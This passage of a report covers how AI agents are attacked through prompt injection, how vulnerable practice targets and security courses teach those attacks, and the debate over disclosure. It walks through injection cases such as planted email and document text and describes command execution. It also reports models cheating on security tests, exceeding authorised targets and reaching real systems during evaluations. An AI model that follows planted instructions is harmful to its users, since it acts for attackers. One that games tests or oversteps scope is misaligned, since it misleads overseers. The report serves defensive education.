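# Teaching People to Attack AI Agents: Courses, Practice Targets and the Disclosure Debate

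## AI agents, how they are attacked, and what gets published

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can act as well as answer. The model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, takes in text and produces more text. The tools are ordinary software, such as a mailbox, a calendar, a payment service or a terminal that runs code. Free and paid courses now teach people to attack agents, often using practice agents built with deliberate flaws. The same lessons help both people who defend real systems and people who want to break into them. People in computer security have argued before about whether to teach virus writing and whether to publish exploits, which are code or text that takes advantage of a flaw. The debate has returned because agents can send email, spend money and run programs, and because the weakness behind many attacks on them has no complete fix so far.

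### Tools and permissions

A model without tools can only advise. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, describes how the model lists the steps while the user opens the calendar, finds the document and sends the email.

With tools, the model takes over those steps by writing instructions. The developer gives it a list of tools with a short description of each. When a request comes in, the model writes a structured instruction that names a tool and fills in the inputs. The software around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes either another instruction or an answer for the user. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes agents in terms of this loop and points out that it is exposed because whatever a tool returns becomes part of the model's input, including text from untrusted people.

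Many agents make these calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a published standard for connecting models to tools and data, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) illustrates it with a travel assistant. The user types a few words about a trip abroad, and the assistant works out the nearest international airport, looks up visa rules, recommends flights and compiles an itinerary. A client library turns each of the model's requests into a protocol message, a server matches the message to a tool, and the result travels back the same way. In July 2026 the maintainers' Model Context Protocol (2026) blog reported close to half a billion downloads a month of the standard's main software kits.

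A permission is what an agent may do with a tool, such as read mail, send mail, make payments or run code. Six national cyber agencies say in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that organisations often grant permissions too broadly. Their examples are everyday ones, such as a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings or an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Broad permissions can lead to damage even without an attacker. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a news report about an assistant whose user wanted gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal.

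Some products ask the user to confirm an action even when the agent already has permission to take it. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* explains that the company often designs agents to ask before they send an email or complete a purchase, and the July version of MCP gives tools a new way to pause during a call and ask the user to confirm. But the protocol cannot force developers to use such checks. The NSA also warns that after a user approves a server, the server can often change what it does or what data it reaches without new approval.

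### One hostile email

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or operator's. In the direct form, the attacker is the user, such as a customer who gets a shop's chatbot to reveal the private instructions its owner gave it. A jailbreak is a closely related attack that gets a model to produce output its developer has restricted. In the indirect form, a third party plants the text in something the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a code file, and NIST notes that the victim is then often the user. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), an audit of the published literature on attacks, uses "prompt injection" only for the indirect form.

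In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe an everyday scenario they built for a public attack competition. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and the assistant calls its mail tool, which returns the contents of the inbox. One message concerns a contract deadline that will cost the user money if it passes. Another looks like marketing but comes from an attacker, who has put instructions in it for the assistant. If the attack succeeds, the assistant marks the deadline message as read and leaves it out of the summary, and the user sees nothing odd.

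The attacker in this story used the assistant's own, fairly limited permissions. The attacker did not steal a password, and the mail program worked as intended. A product that requires confirmation before sending or buying might well not require it before marking a message as read. Attacks on agents with broader permissions can do more damage. The six agencies describe phishing emails that lead a mail-monitoring agent to download malware, and an agent that can make payments or run code exposes whatever those tools can reach.

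The scenario shows a possible effect but gives little evidence of how often it happens. Dziemian and colleagues let attackers see the conversation in advance and told them which action to aim for, information that a stranger sending mail would rarely have.

### Why this differs from an ordinary software bug

The usual comparison is with SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. A visitor types something into a box on a web page, the site passes it to the database, and the database runs part of it as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

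A language model does not keep instructions separate from data. It receives both as text and predicts what comes next. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the input as one continuous stream containing the operator's instructions, the user's request, retrieved pages and the model's own earlier reasoning. Labels mark where each part came from, and training is meant to teach the model to treat material from a tool as information and never as instructions. The paper's experiments show that models do not reliably heed the labels. In the email case, the user's request and the stranger's message are in the same stream, distinguished mainly by their labels.

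NIST regards this as a flaw similar to the one behind SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C considers the comparison dangerous because it leads developers to expect the same fix. The two positions are compatible, since the flaws can be similar even though prompt injection lacks an equivalent fix. He prefers an older idea, the "confused deputy", which is a program with privileges that someone with fewer privileges induces to act for them. Programmers can fix a classical confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is inherently confusable, so designers should limit what it can do after an attack succeeds. He also passes on a rule of thumb that a model reading a stranger's text should have no more privileges than the stranger. The rule is good but hard to apply to an assistant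 whose job is to handle strangers' mail.

OpenAI took a similar view that month, saying that the problem may never be fully solved, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*. Models have improved a great deal since. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. The article also reports that on a more general test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes another model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust on an external benchmark of indirect injection.

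These results are evidence that agents are not defenceless. But they are success rates against only the attacks that testers tried, whereas separating commands from data in a database rules out a whole class of attacks. The programmer Willison (2026) reached about the right conclusion after some 6,000 attempts to attack one AI assistant had failed. He accepted that training makes the attacks much harder, but still advised against deploying an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

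Agents have ordinary bugs as well. The software company Red Hat compares two cases from 2025. In the first, an MCP server meant to confine an agent to certain folders checked file locations badly, which let an attacker reach files outside them. Its developers fixed the check, which protected users who upgraded. In the second, text an attacker posted on a public page of the code-sharing site GitHub could lead a user's assistant to copy private material into public view. Red Hat attributes this case to the agent's trust in outside text and its broad access, and finds no classic software bug in the code of the MCP server involved. It advises narrowing permissions and monitoring traffic, which reduces the danger but doesn't remove it.

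### Four things a person can publish

People who argue about "publishing attacks" often have different objects in mind. Four are worth keeping apart.

| Material | Who can use it | Skill it demands | Whether a fix cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of a vulnerability in one product | The vendor, its customers, and attackers who find copies without the update | Considerable, if the report contains no working exploit | Yes, for each user who installs the fix |
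| General technique | Anyone who builds, tests or attacks agents | Moderate: the reader must still write an attack and adapt it | No single fix; training and design lower the success rate |
| Working exploit or set of attack strings | Anyone who can run it or paste it | Very little | Sometimes, for that exact version; variants may survive |
| Course or practice target | Learners, whatever their purpose | Little at the start, since the course supplies the rest | No; the skill outlasts any repair |

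A vulnerability is a flaw in a particular system, and vulnerability reports are the most familiar of the four. The NSA gives the example of MCP Inspector, a program for testing MCP servers, which had a flaw that let attackers run code through crafted messages until version 0.14.1 fixed it. The report is now useful for teaching, but attackers can also use it against anyone who hasn't updated. The custom of telling the vendor first and publishing after a fix or a deadline developed around cases like this.

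A technique is a general method of attack that works on many systems, and many techniques have already been published. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* found prompt injection in 192 papers and jailbreaking in 712, so explaining in general terms that hostile email can misdirect an assistant adds very little to what attackers know. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of jailbreaks, named the broad strategies that had worked and notified no vendor, on the grounds that the literature had long described those strategies. It withheld the exact prompts because they could help an attacker without doing much for research.

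*Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026), by contrast, favours publication. It argues that because its attack on an OpenAI model needs only ordinary access and the ability to write a prompt, concealing the method protects hardly anyone, while publishing it lets others build defences. OpenAI received the details first, and the paper redacts the harmful examples. But an attack that is easy to run may still be hard to find. Dziemian and colleagues identified five templates in their competition that carried over between models and tasks with only small changes of wording, and the most successful worked in 21 of 41 scenarios. Four of the five each came from a single participant, out of 464. Some of those people may have started from tricks already in circulation, so the figure doesn't prove that secrecy would have worked. It does suggest that few people have the skill to turn a known technique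 into a reusable template, and that publishing the template lets people without that skill use it.

Vendors also can't reliably stop an attack by blocking its exact wording. David C warns against filters that look for known phrases, since an attacker can reword a prompt endlessly. Some researchers therefore withhold working attack material. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports only aggregate success rates and offers its attack generator to vetted researchers on request.

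Courses and practice targets differ from other published material on attacks because they need not disclose a flaw in anyone's product. A practice target is a system built with known flaws so that learners can attack it lawfully. The NSA mentions public labs and researchers who have released deliberately weak MCP servers to show how easily such servers can be compromised. The defensive case for teaching is strong. David C observes that even experienced web developers understand prompt injection poorly, and he says the first step in reducing the risk is to make developers aware of it. Still, a learner who has worked out how to make a practice assistant drop a message from its summary has also learned something about real mail assistants, and will still know it after any product is updated.

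When a bug affects a single product, part of the dispute over publishing it ends once users install the fix, because details that once helped attackers then mostly help students. Prompt injection has no such fix to wait for, and developers who need to see how an assistant goes wrong read the same material as attackers. How openly should people teach each of the four?

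## How deliberately vulnerable agents are built for practice

Practice targets for agents follow a design that web security adopted years ago. People learning to attack websites can't legally practise on a stranger's site, and few companies will lend a working one to beginners. Volunteers therefore wrote websites full of known flaws, which learners could install on their own computers and attack as often as they liked. Two of the best known are WebGoat, from the non-profit security foundation OWASP, and Damn Vulnerable Web Application (DVWA).

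OWASP's Mutillidae II was an attempt to combine more features in one practice application. According to SANS, a security training company, people who test web applications need hands-on practice to learn the work and prepare for exams. Several good practice applications already existed, but few covered many kinds of flaw, and none combined automatic recovery, built-in hints and different levels of difficulty. Mutillidae II offered about forty documented vulnerabilities, along with tutorials, videos and a way to restore the database after an attack damaged it.

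The makers of agent targets openly acknowledge borrowing from earlier web targets such as DVWA. OpenA2A describes its *damn-vulnerable-ai-agent* as "The DVWA of AI agents", and Kyze-Labs makes much the same comparison for its *Damn Vulnerable MCP Server (DVMCP)*. Agent targets keep the hints, resets and difficulty levels, but add a language model, either inside the target or connected to it, so a learner can often attack by writing ordinary sentences.

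### The parts of a practice target

Kyze-Labs starts with an invented company, NovaTech Solutions, which has six departments and 28 tools that let an agent search employee records, pay invoices, deploy software, reply to support tickets and email customers. The company is described in detail because misuse of a permission looks serious only when it affects something the company does. A learner who gets an agent to accept a false expense claim can see at once why the agent shouldn't have had that much freedom.

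The data behind the tools is obviously fake. NovaTech's 25 employees have Social Security numbers with a prefix that no real number has, and its customers have credit card numbers reserved for testing. If a learner sends the records to the wrong place or posts a screenshot, no real person is harmed.

Practice agents get their language models from different sources. Kyze-Labs supplies tools but no model. The learner connects the tools to an AI program they already use, such as Claude Desktop or Cursor, or calls them by hand from a browser page without a model. In Season 4 of GitHub's free Secure Code Game, the player opens a terminal and talks to ProdBot, a coding assistant that GitHub wrote to be attacked. ProdBot runs on models from GitHub's own service, according to GitHub's *Hack the AI agent*. OpenA2A lets learners run its agents on a simulated language model with no outside connections,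 or paste in a key for a real one to see some attacks run live.

Whether a practice agent uses a real or simulated model affects what people learn. With a real model, the same attack may work once and fail the next time, and an exercise can stop working when the provider updates the model. A simulated model is free and repeatable, but it can presumably respond only to the kinds of attack its author thought of.

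Some of the planted flaws are ordinary bugs, such as a tool that passes whatever it receives straight to a database. Others exist only because a model reads the text, such as instructions for the agent hidden in a job application or support ticket. Kyze-Labs includes both kinds and sorts its flaws into 19 categories. All the NovaTech departments share one database, so a weakness in one department's tool can expose the others' records.

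None of the ten beginner challenges has prompt injection as its category, and the first that does is number 11. A learner who stopped after the beginner level would have practised attacks on databases, file paths and access rights that web developers have known about for decades. Agent security training can therefore contain a good deal of older material. Including it is reasonable, since Red Hat's two cases from 2025 showed that agents suffer from both kinds of weakness.

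A target also needs a way to show the learner that an attack has worked. In a capture-the-flag exercise (CTF), the learner proves success by retrieving a hidden token, the flag. ProdBot uses a file called password.txt, and a player who can read it has found a vulnerability. Kyze-Labs and OpenA2A also provide listeners, small programs that act as the attacker's server and record any data they receive. These checks are useful because nobody has to judge whether the attack succeeded.

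Kyze-Labs and GitHub raise the difficulty in different ways. At Kyze-Labs' beginner level, the tools check nothing and show full error messages, and learners get every hint. The intermediate tools block some destructive commands, hide part of the sensitive data and log anything sent outside the company. The advanced level adds a list of forbidden commands and a limit on how often tools run. The expert level adds filters and simulated approval delays, and removes the hints. Learners who work through the levels see how much a partial defence stops.

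GitHub instead gives its agent, ProdBot, more capabilities at each level. ProdBot starts by running commands in a restricted workspace. At level 2 it can browse a simulated web of news, sports and shopping sites, at level 3 it connects to MCP servers, and at level 4 it gets a memory and ready-made plug-ins. By level 5, six agents work together. Each upgrade looks reasonable but gives an attacker another way in. This is probably the more useful lesson for someone who builds agents, because it follows the order in which real products gain permissions.

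The last part is isolation. OpenA2A and Kyze-Labs can run in containers, which separate a program from the rest of the computer, and ProdBot runs in Codespaces, GitHub's online workspaces, so the player installs nothing. OpenA2A and Kyze-Labs also warn users never to deploy their targets in production. The isolation is incomplete, though. OpenA2A includes a command that sends its practice agents to browse a live website containing injection attempts. And if a learner connects the NovaTech tools to an everyday assistant, that assistant may also be able to read their real mailbox. The planted text would then reach an agent with real permissions, so it's safer to keep a separate installation for practice.

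### How the main targets compare

Harish Santhanalakshmi Ganesan's practice target has almost the same name as Kyze-Labs' server but is smaller. Its SourcePulse catalogue entry, *damn-vulnerable-MCP-server*, lists ten challenges with solution guides. The challenges include excessive permissions, stolen access tokens and a tool that changes after the user has approved it, the MCP weakness the NSA warned about.

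| Target | What the learner attacks | Size | What follows a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganesan's server, as SourcePulse lists it | MCP servers | 10 challenges at three levels | Solution guides |
| Kyze-Labs' server | The tools of an invented company | 28 tools, 38 challenges at four levels | A database reset; all 38 challenges are attacks |
| OpenA2A's Damn Vulnerable AI Agent | A collection of agents with different weaknesses | 19 agents, 22 challenges at four levels | Scan, fix and scan again; three agents have protected twins |
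| GitHub's Secure Code Game, Season 4 | One assistant that gains abilities | Five levels, about two hours | Fixing is part of the series, though GitHub describes only the attack for this season |

Figures like these go out of date quickly. In version 0.9.2 of OpenA2A's target, the tagline still says 17 agents, but the full list has 19, and the number of ready-made scenarios is 85 in one place and 86 in another.

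The number of users also seems to vary a lot, so the number of challenges in a target is a poor guide to how many people learn from it. GitHub says more than 10,000 developers have played the Secure Code Game across its seasons. SourcePulse counted 1,175 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, for Ganesan's server. OpenA2A's package had 21 downloads a week when the security company Socket listed it, which excludes people who run the container version.

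### One exercise, from attack to repair

OpenA2A's practice target includes pairs of agents that run the same code and differ only in their protection, so a learner can follow one attack through to its fix. One pair is RAGBot and RAGBot-AIM. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, meaning the agent searches a collection of documents and answers from what it finds. AIM is OpenA2A's own product for enforcing permissions.

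The learner starts the agents on their own computer, and the demonstration opens a listener there to stand in for the attacker. RAGBot then receives a document containing a planted instruction to send information to an outside address. This is indirect prompt injection, as in the email case, except that the instruction is in a document collection. RAGBot follows the instruction, and the listener shows that the data has arrived.

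RAGBot-AIM gets the same document and also tries to send the data, but it only has permission to read its documents and reply in the chat. AIM therefore blocks the attempt to send data to a web address and records it, so nothing reaches the listener. If the learner then turns AIM off and runs the exercise again, RAGBot-AIM leaks the data just as RAGBot did, which confirms that the permission check prevented the leak.

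The attack misleads the model in both runs. The repair leaves the model unchanged and limits what it can do once misled, which is what David C recommended for prompt injection in general. A learner who sees the second run will find it hard to keep believing that a better-worded warning to the model would solve the problem.

OpenA2A acknowledges that AIM blocks only one outbound action in this exercise, that information could still leak through the agent's replies in the chat, and that the demonstration doesn't justify the claim that AIM "secures the agent". The demonstration is also an advertisement, since OpenA2A's documentation matches each class of attack with one of its own products. Any system that enforced permissions outside the model could have blocked the same action. The fix also wouldn't suit an assistant whose job includes sending email, because its designer would have to decide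 which recipients and contents to allow.

In this exercise the learner switches on a repair that someone else wrote. In the first season of GitHub's game, players write the repair themselves. *Build a secure code mindset with the GitHub Secure Code Game* (Katsioloudes, 2023) describes how they rewrite the faulty code, run it to make sure it still does its job, and try the exploits supplied with the level to make sure those now fail. Both checks are necessary, because an email assistant that never opened any email would resist every hostile message but be useless.

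Season 3 applied the same idea to language models, and GitHub's *A free hands-on course on AI security* is subtitled "Hack the LLM and then fix it". The second check is weaker there, because a player who stops a supplied prompt from working may only have blocked that wording, while stopping a supplied exploit against ordinary code often means removing the cause. A good repair exercise for agents would test the fix with attacks the player hasn't seen, or test whether a misled agent can still do damage.

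### What a planted flaw leaves out

Someone attacking a practice target knows it has a flaw, so they avoid one of the harder parts of testing a real product, deciding where to look and when to give up. The testing company Irregular therefore built a separate set of tests without planted flaws. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model attacks current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with a goal but no prepared route to it. GPT-6 Astra did much better than an earlier model on the easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither solved any in the top difficulty class.

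Practice targets also contain few irrelevant clues. Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLSD*, call CTF exercises an imperfect model of security work because the flags are artificial and the challenges are constructed puzzles. They ran AI agents on 11 web challenges, then added false clues, such as fake flags and pages that led nowhere, without changing the real solution. Agents that still found the flag typically needed about 20 more turns, and some agents followed the decoys or submitted the wrong flag. The study tested models, not people, but human testers also have to tell real signs of weakness from irrelevant ones, and most practice targets give little training in that.

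Another drawback of flags is that they work well when the harm is a stolen secret, because the secret itself proves the theft, but much of the harm an agent can do involves no secret. The hidden deadline email and the lost place on the gym's waiting list are examples. Kyze-Labs comes closer to this kind of harm with challenges about expense fraud and negative balances, while ProdBot's players look for the same password file at every level. Someone who learned only from targets like ProdBot might protect an agent's files carefully but let it use the calendar without restriction.

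A learner needs an attack to work only once, but a company that runs an assistant for a million people needs to know how often the attack works against the current model with all the usual confirmations switched on. Practice targets can't supply that number. OpenA2A publishes results for five of its agents against seven attacks, ranging from no successes against SecureBot to 86% against LegacyBot. But OpenA2A made LegacyBot weak on purpose, so the 86% doesn't show how real products would fare.

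The targets can teach people to recognise a pattern. GitHub says it wants players to develop an instinct for where agents go wrong, and links the game to a real vulnerability in OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant that partly inspired ProdBot. A malicious link could steal a user's login token and give the attacker full control of that user's assistant. Players can learn from that bug, without reproducing it, that an agent's access is worth stealing. Two hours with ProdBot are probably well spent for a developer who has never seen a web page redirect an assistant, as long as they don't treat finishing level 5 as a test of their own product.

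### AI systems train on the same exercises

Researchers also use CTF exercises to train AI systems to attack software and to measure how well they do it, because a captured flag gives a computer a clear signal of success. The targets are mostly ordinary programs rather than other agents.

The clearest example of training models uses challenges first made to teach people. Arizona State University runs pwn.college, a public archive of security challenges with users in 145 countries. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned 658 of these challenges into practice environments for models. Setting one up can take an expert an hour. They had a language model write the set-up files in about half a second per challenge, and 650 of the 658 passed automatic checks three times in a row.

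They then let two models attempt the challenges and saved the runs that captured a flag. They kept at most two runs per challenge, which left 486 recordings of successful attacks on 274 challenges. Other models trained on those recordings scored up to 9.9 percentage points higher on three standard tests. The best of them solved 31.9% of the test challenges on the first attempt, which was a record for openly downloadable models in August 2025, though stronger models have long since passed it.

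Zhuo and colleagues collected 8,361 solutions that human players had written up and posted after competitions, and found matches for 150 of the challenges. When they gave a model a matching solution as a hint, with the flag removed, its success rate rose by as much as 64% in relative terms. They later deleted the hints from the recordings, so the trained models saw only the successful attacks. The players had written their solutions for other players, but anyone who publishes a solution guide today, including one that comes with a practice target for agents, should assume that AI developers may also train on it.

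*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a test, not a training course. Its 898 tasks come from real vulnerabilities in widely used programs, the Chrome browser's engine for running web-page code, and the core of the Linux operating system. Developers have since fixed these flaws (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*). For each task, the model receives the vulnerable code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The model must then turn the flaw into a working exploit on an isolated machine and retrieve a flag that it can reach only by running code without permission.

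Wang and colleagues had a second AI system read the record of each successful run and decide whether the model used the assigned flaw or got in some other way. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags within the two-hour limit but used the assigned flaw in only 157 cases, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 but used it in only 120. Finding another way in is impressive, but it is a poor measure of the skill under test. Human learners do this too, and instructors who check only the flag won't know when it happens.

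These results came from favourable conditions. The companies had switched off the safeguards that normally restrict such requests, and the researchers had disabled standard defences in the target software. When the researchers turned those defences back on and repeated the solved tasks, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. Each model had one attempt per task. Some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, so the highest possible score is unknown.

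Progress since then has been fast. The best result in May 2026 was about 17% of the tasks. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 42.4% for the new model and 30.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran its models without a time limit, so the May and September figures aren't strictly comparable, but the rise is too large to dismiss. Because models might have seen old vulnerabilities during training, OpenAI also built a small test from 20 flaws in Chrome's engine that were at most three months old, and GPT-6 Astra still scored 39.0%.

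A high score can also mislead because the model cheated. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 security tasks and audited every run. When the models were not told to avoid cheating, 37.1% of passes involved it, for example by looking up a published solution or taking the flag from the test system itself. Counting only honest solutions lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. Strict warnings reduced cheating but did not eliminate it.

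Few of these tests measure whether the model can also repair the flaws it exploits. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measured both, using 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards. OpenAI's coding agent could exploit 32.5% of them and repair 90%, and Anthropic's could exploit 57.5% and repair 87.5%. Those figures date from May 2025 and are a poor guide to current models. Both agents did best at repair, which a test that scored only attacks would have missed. This is also a reason to give human learners a repair stage.

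In 2026, models in some of these exercises gained access to real outside systems. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which misconfigured tests had given Claude models this access, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI models had entered the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face during a run of ExploitGym.

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic says it believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. It recommends checking every route to the internet before a test begins, monitoring the test as it runs and telling the model which systems it may attack. It also found that it had never tested its models on an exercise that had no solution within the permitted scope and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. This matters to makers of practice targets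 because a broken challenge gives a persistent attacker a reason to look outside the exercise. Zhuo and colleagues' automatic checks, for instance, confirmed that each challenge started and responded, which doesn't guarantee that anyone can solve it.

Newer models may be better at staying within bounds. OpenAI tested what its models did when a security task was very hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But learners can still choose an older model. A warning in the documentation may be enough for a person who practises by hand, but someone who uses an AI agent to attack the same target should first block every connection the exercise doesn't need. If the attacking model runs on a company's servers, the learner has to leave one connection open and restrict it to that company.

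## What the courses teach and who can take them

Practice targets give learners something to attack but often don't explain what the attack means for a real product. Courses add explanations, a sensible order and sometimes a certificate. In 2026, people can take one of these courses without giving a name, but another ends with candidates showing a passport on webcam. Several courses call their subject AI red teaming, which means attacking an AI system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

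### A free course with no sign-up

AI Red Team Academy is free and open source, with eight modules, more than 60 hours of material and eight labs. The learner downloads the labs, starts them with a few commands and attacks a language model running on the same computer. The instructions include no sign-up step and the labs need no outside service, so people can take the course anonymously. The course assumes some Python, some command-line experience and a basic idea of machine learning.

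The fourth module is about agents. In its lab, several agents share the work of a fictional customer service department. The learner takes control of one agent, uses it to influence the others and extracts data through their tools. Finally, the learner builds and tests defences based on the "zero trust" principle, under which no part of a system accepts a message merely because it came from another part.

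Most of the practical work involves attacking. Only about nine of the 68 tasks in the eight labs have the learner build, test or plan a defence. This is a rough measure, since some tasks take much longer than others and the reading also covers remedies. Legal and ethical considerations are one of ten topics in the first module.

The academy says it covers similar ground to commercial certifications, and judging by the syllabuses, that's fair. Students who pay for a certification mainly gain someone to teach or examine them.

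### Courses open to anyone who pays

PentesterLab's *AI Security* badge advertises 58 exercises, but only seven were available in mid-November 2026. The other 51, including every exercise on agents and MCP, were marked "Coming soon". In the seven available exercises, the learner tries to get a chatbot to reveal a secret, at first with no protection and later with filters on the questions or the answers. Among the planned exercises, one has a support agent with a database tool it doesn't need, and another has an email assistant that passes a hostile message on to the next assistant. All 58 descriptions set an attack as the task, and none includes a repair.

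The Linux Foundation's *Offensive AI Exploits and Security (LFWS320)* is a live, instructor-led course with labs in the cloud. It covers all ten classes of weakness on OWASP's list for applications built on language models. Students should already know web security and be able to read and modify Python. Of the eight units that describe a particular attack, five also name a defence. For example, the unit on misusing an agent's tools includes "tool scoping", which means limiting what each tool can do. The foundation also expects students to be able to recommend safer designs after the course.

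SANS's *SEC536* takes three days with an instructor or 18 hours of self-study, and prepares students for a certificate in testing AI systems. Two of its 15 labs are specifically about attacking agents and MCP servers. SANS says the course pairs each technique with the design decision, control or warning sign that would have stopped it. But none of the lab titles mentions a repair, so students probably hear about defences more than they build them.

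SANS also promises to teach the measured success rate of each jailbreak technique, which most practice targets don't supply. Students keep a copy of the lab environment and can repeat its 21 exercises for as long as they like.

### OffSec's exam and what its checks protect

OffSec's *AI-300* opened on 31 March 2026. It costs at least $1,749, takes 50 to 100 hours and is meant for experienced security professionals. The syllabus (OffSec, 2026) has 11 modules, including one each on attacking single agents, groups of agents, and MCP and other tool connections. No module is about repair. Two include instruction in avoiding detection, either by not alerting defenders or by "maintaining stealth". Professional testers need this skill to check whether a client's monitoring works, and intruders need it to avoid being caught.

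The exam lasts 24 hours and takes place on the network of a fictional company. According to the OffSec exam guide, the network has ten machines, two of which have no planted flaw and are there for realism, so candidates get some practice at recognising when a machine isn't worth more time. The pass mark is 75 points out of 100. In the guide, the machines with AI weaknesses are worth 75 points and everything else is worth 25, so nobody can pass on conventional hacking alone.

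Candidates then have another 24 hours to write up their attacks in enough detail for a competent reader to repeat them by copying and pasting. The guide doesn't call for recommended fixes, although a client paying for a test would surely want them. It encourages candidates to use AI at every stage and warns that those who don't will probably find the exam extremely hard.

OffSec checks identity more thoroughly than the other providers say they do. Before an exam, candidates must show a government photo ID to the webcam and use the webcam to scan the room. OffSec turns away people under 16 and asks for a parent's signature from those between 16 and 18. It also asks for ID from anyone whose account fails an "SDN check". SDN usually refers to the US Treasury's list of sanctioned people.

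These checks restrict who can earn the certificate more than who can learn the material. An adult whose account isn't flagged can apparently buy the course and study all 11 modules without showing ID. The exam is optional, and OffSec has a procedure for giving professional training credits to people who skip it. Unlike taking the free course, buying this one leaves a record.

OffSec's *Academic Policy* has 12 rules, which still apply after the course ends. The last forbids students to use the training illegally, unethically or to harm anyone. The other 11 mostly protect the exams and course materials from cheating and copying. OffSec can revoke a student's certificates and ban them for life. These penalties are a serious threat to someone with a career in security, but they would hardly deter a criminal who doesn't want a certificate.

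### A university exercise that repairs the agent

*A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (Feng and Baker-Robinson, 2025) describes a course at Portland State University. Students first compare language models, then use them to build applications, and then attack a set of vulnerable applications. Finally, they test models on security work, such as finding and fixing flaws in code. These problems have known answers, so students can tell when the model is wrong.

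The agent exercise begins while students are still learning to build. They get an agent connected to a database through a ready-made set of tools, so a user can ask for information in plain English. In an ordinary request, the user names a person and the agent looks up that person's password hash, as intended. A password hash is the scrambled form in which a system stores a password.

The tools let the agent do far more to the database than look things up. If a user asks the agent to delete a table of data, it may do so. A user can also carry out SQL injection through the conversation by entering a database command where a name should be.

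Students then work with a safer agent. Its only tool runs the password lookup query, and ordinary code first checks that the name contains only letters and numbers. The agent can therefore no longer delete anything, and the check on the name stops the hidden command. OpenA2A's RAGBot exercise uses the same kind of repair, but the Portland State students see it in a few lines of code rather than through a vendor's product.

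The safer agent still has a weakness that would make a good follow-up question. The code printed in the paper doesn't check who is asking, so the agent will give anyone's password hash to any user who knows the name. The exercise covers limiting what a tool can do, but not limiting who can use it.

Later in the course, students attack an agent that has two tools, one that searches a collection of documents and one that runs commands on the computer. In one of the documents, an attacker has planted text that imitates how the agent writes down its next step. When a user asks an innocent question about that document's subject, the agent retrieves the document, treats the planted text as its own plan and runs the command it contains. In the paper's demonstration, the user asks about a Pokémon character, and the command only fetches the university's home page.

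Feng and Baker-Robinson compare this to a type of website attack in which untrusted data travels from where it enters to where it can have an effect. They point to two missing checks. The agent's code doesn't clean up what the search returns, and the command tool accepts whatever the agent sends it. Checking the commands is more reliable, because a tool that accepts only a few fixed commands will reject the rest, however persuasive the document is.

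This exercise probably teaches defence better than any other in the courses discussed here, because students see the same agent with and without the flaw and can say exactly what made the difference. People who aren't enrolled can try it too, since the paper includes the code for both versions of the database agent.

### A course that comes with OpenAI's models

The security company SpecterOps launched *Adversary Intelligence: LLM Tradecraft* in partnership with OpenAI on 30 September 2026. *Introducing Adversary Intelligence* (Schroeder, 2026) says the course teaches people to build, evaluate, attack and defend language models and agents. *SpecterOps & OpenAI launch AI security training course* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the course has eight hours of content in three parts, which cover building and assessing AI systems, attacking them, and using AI for security work such as threat modelling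 and reverse engineering.

Students get 30 days of access to the course and a separate 30 days of access to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They also get access to OpenAI's latest models. Enrolment conditions therefore matter more than usual, because students get temporary use of a strong tool as well as the lessons.

The conditions for taking SpecterOps's LLM course are unclear. SpecterOps (2026) invited people to register for free when it opened its online academy in July, but the LLM course wasn't ready then, and a free account may not include every course. Lagonsin says the course is aimed at security practitioners but gives no price and mentions no identity check. SpecterOps belongs to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme for approved security organisations, but that doesn't establish whether its students are vetted or whether the models they use have the usual safeguards.

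### The courses compared

None of these providers says how many hours go to attack and how many to repair, so the table uses the labs, exercises and syllabus units as a guide. "Not stated" means the detail is missing from the course description or, for SpecterOps, from Lagonsin's report. A provider may still set conditions in its general terms or at checkout.

| Course | Price | Identity check | Hours | Attack and repair | Agents and tools | Ethics or authorisation |
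|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Red Team Academy | Free | None | 60 to 80 | About 9 of 68 lab tasks concern defence | Yes | One topic in the first module |
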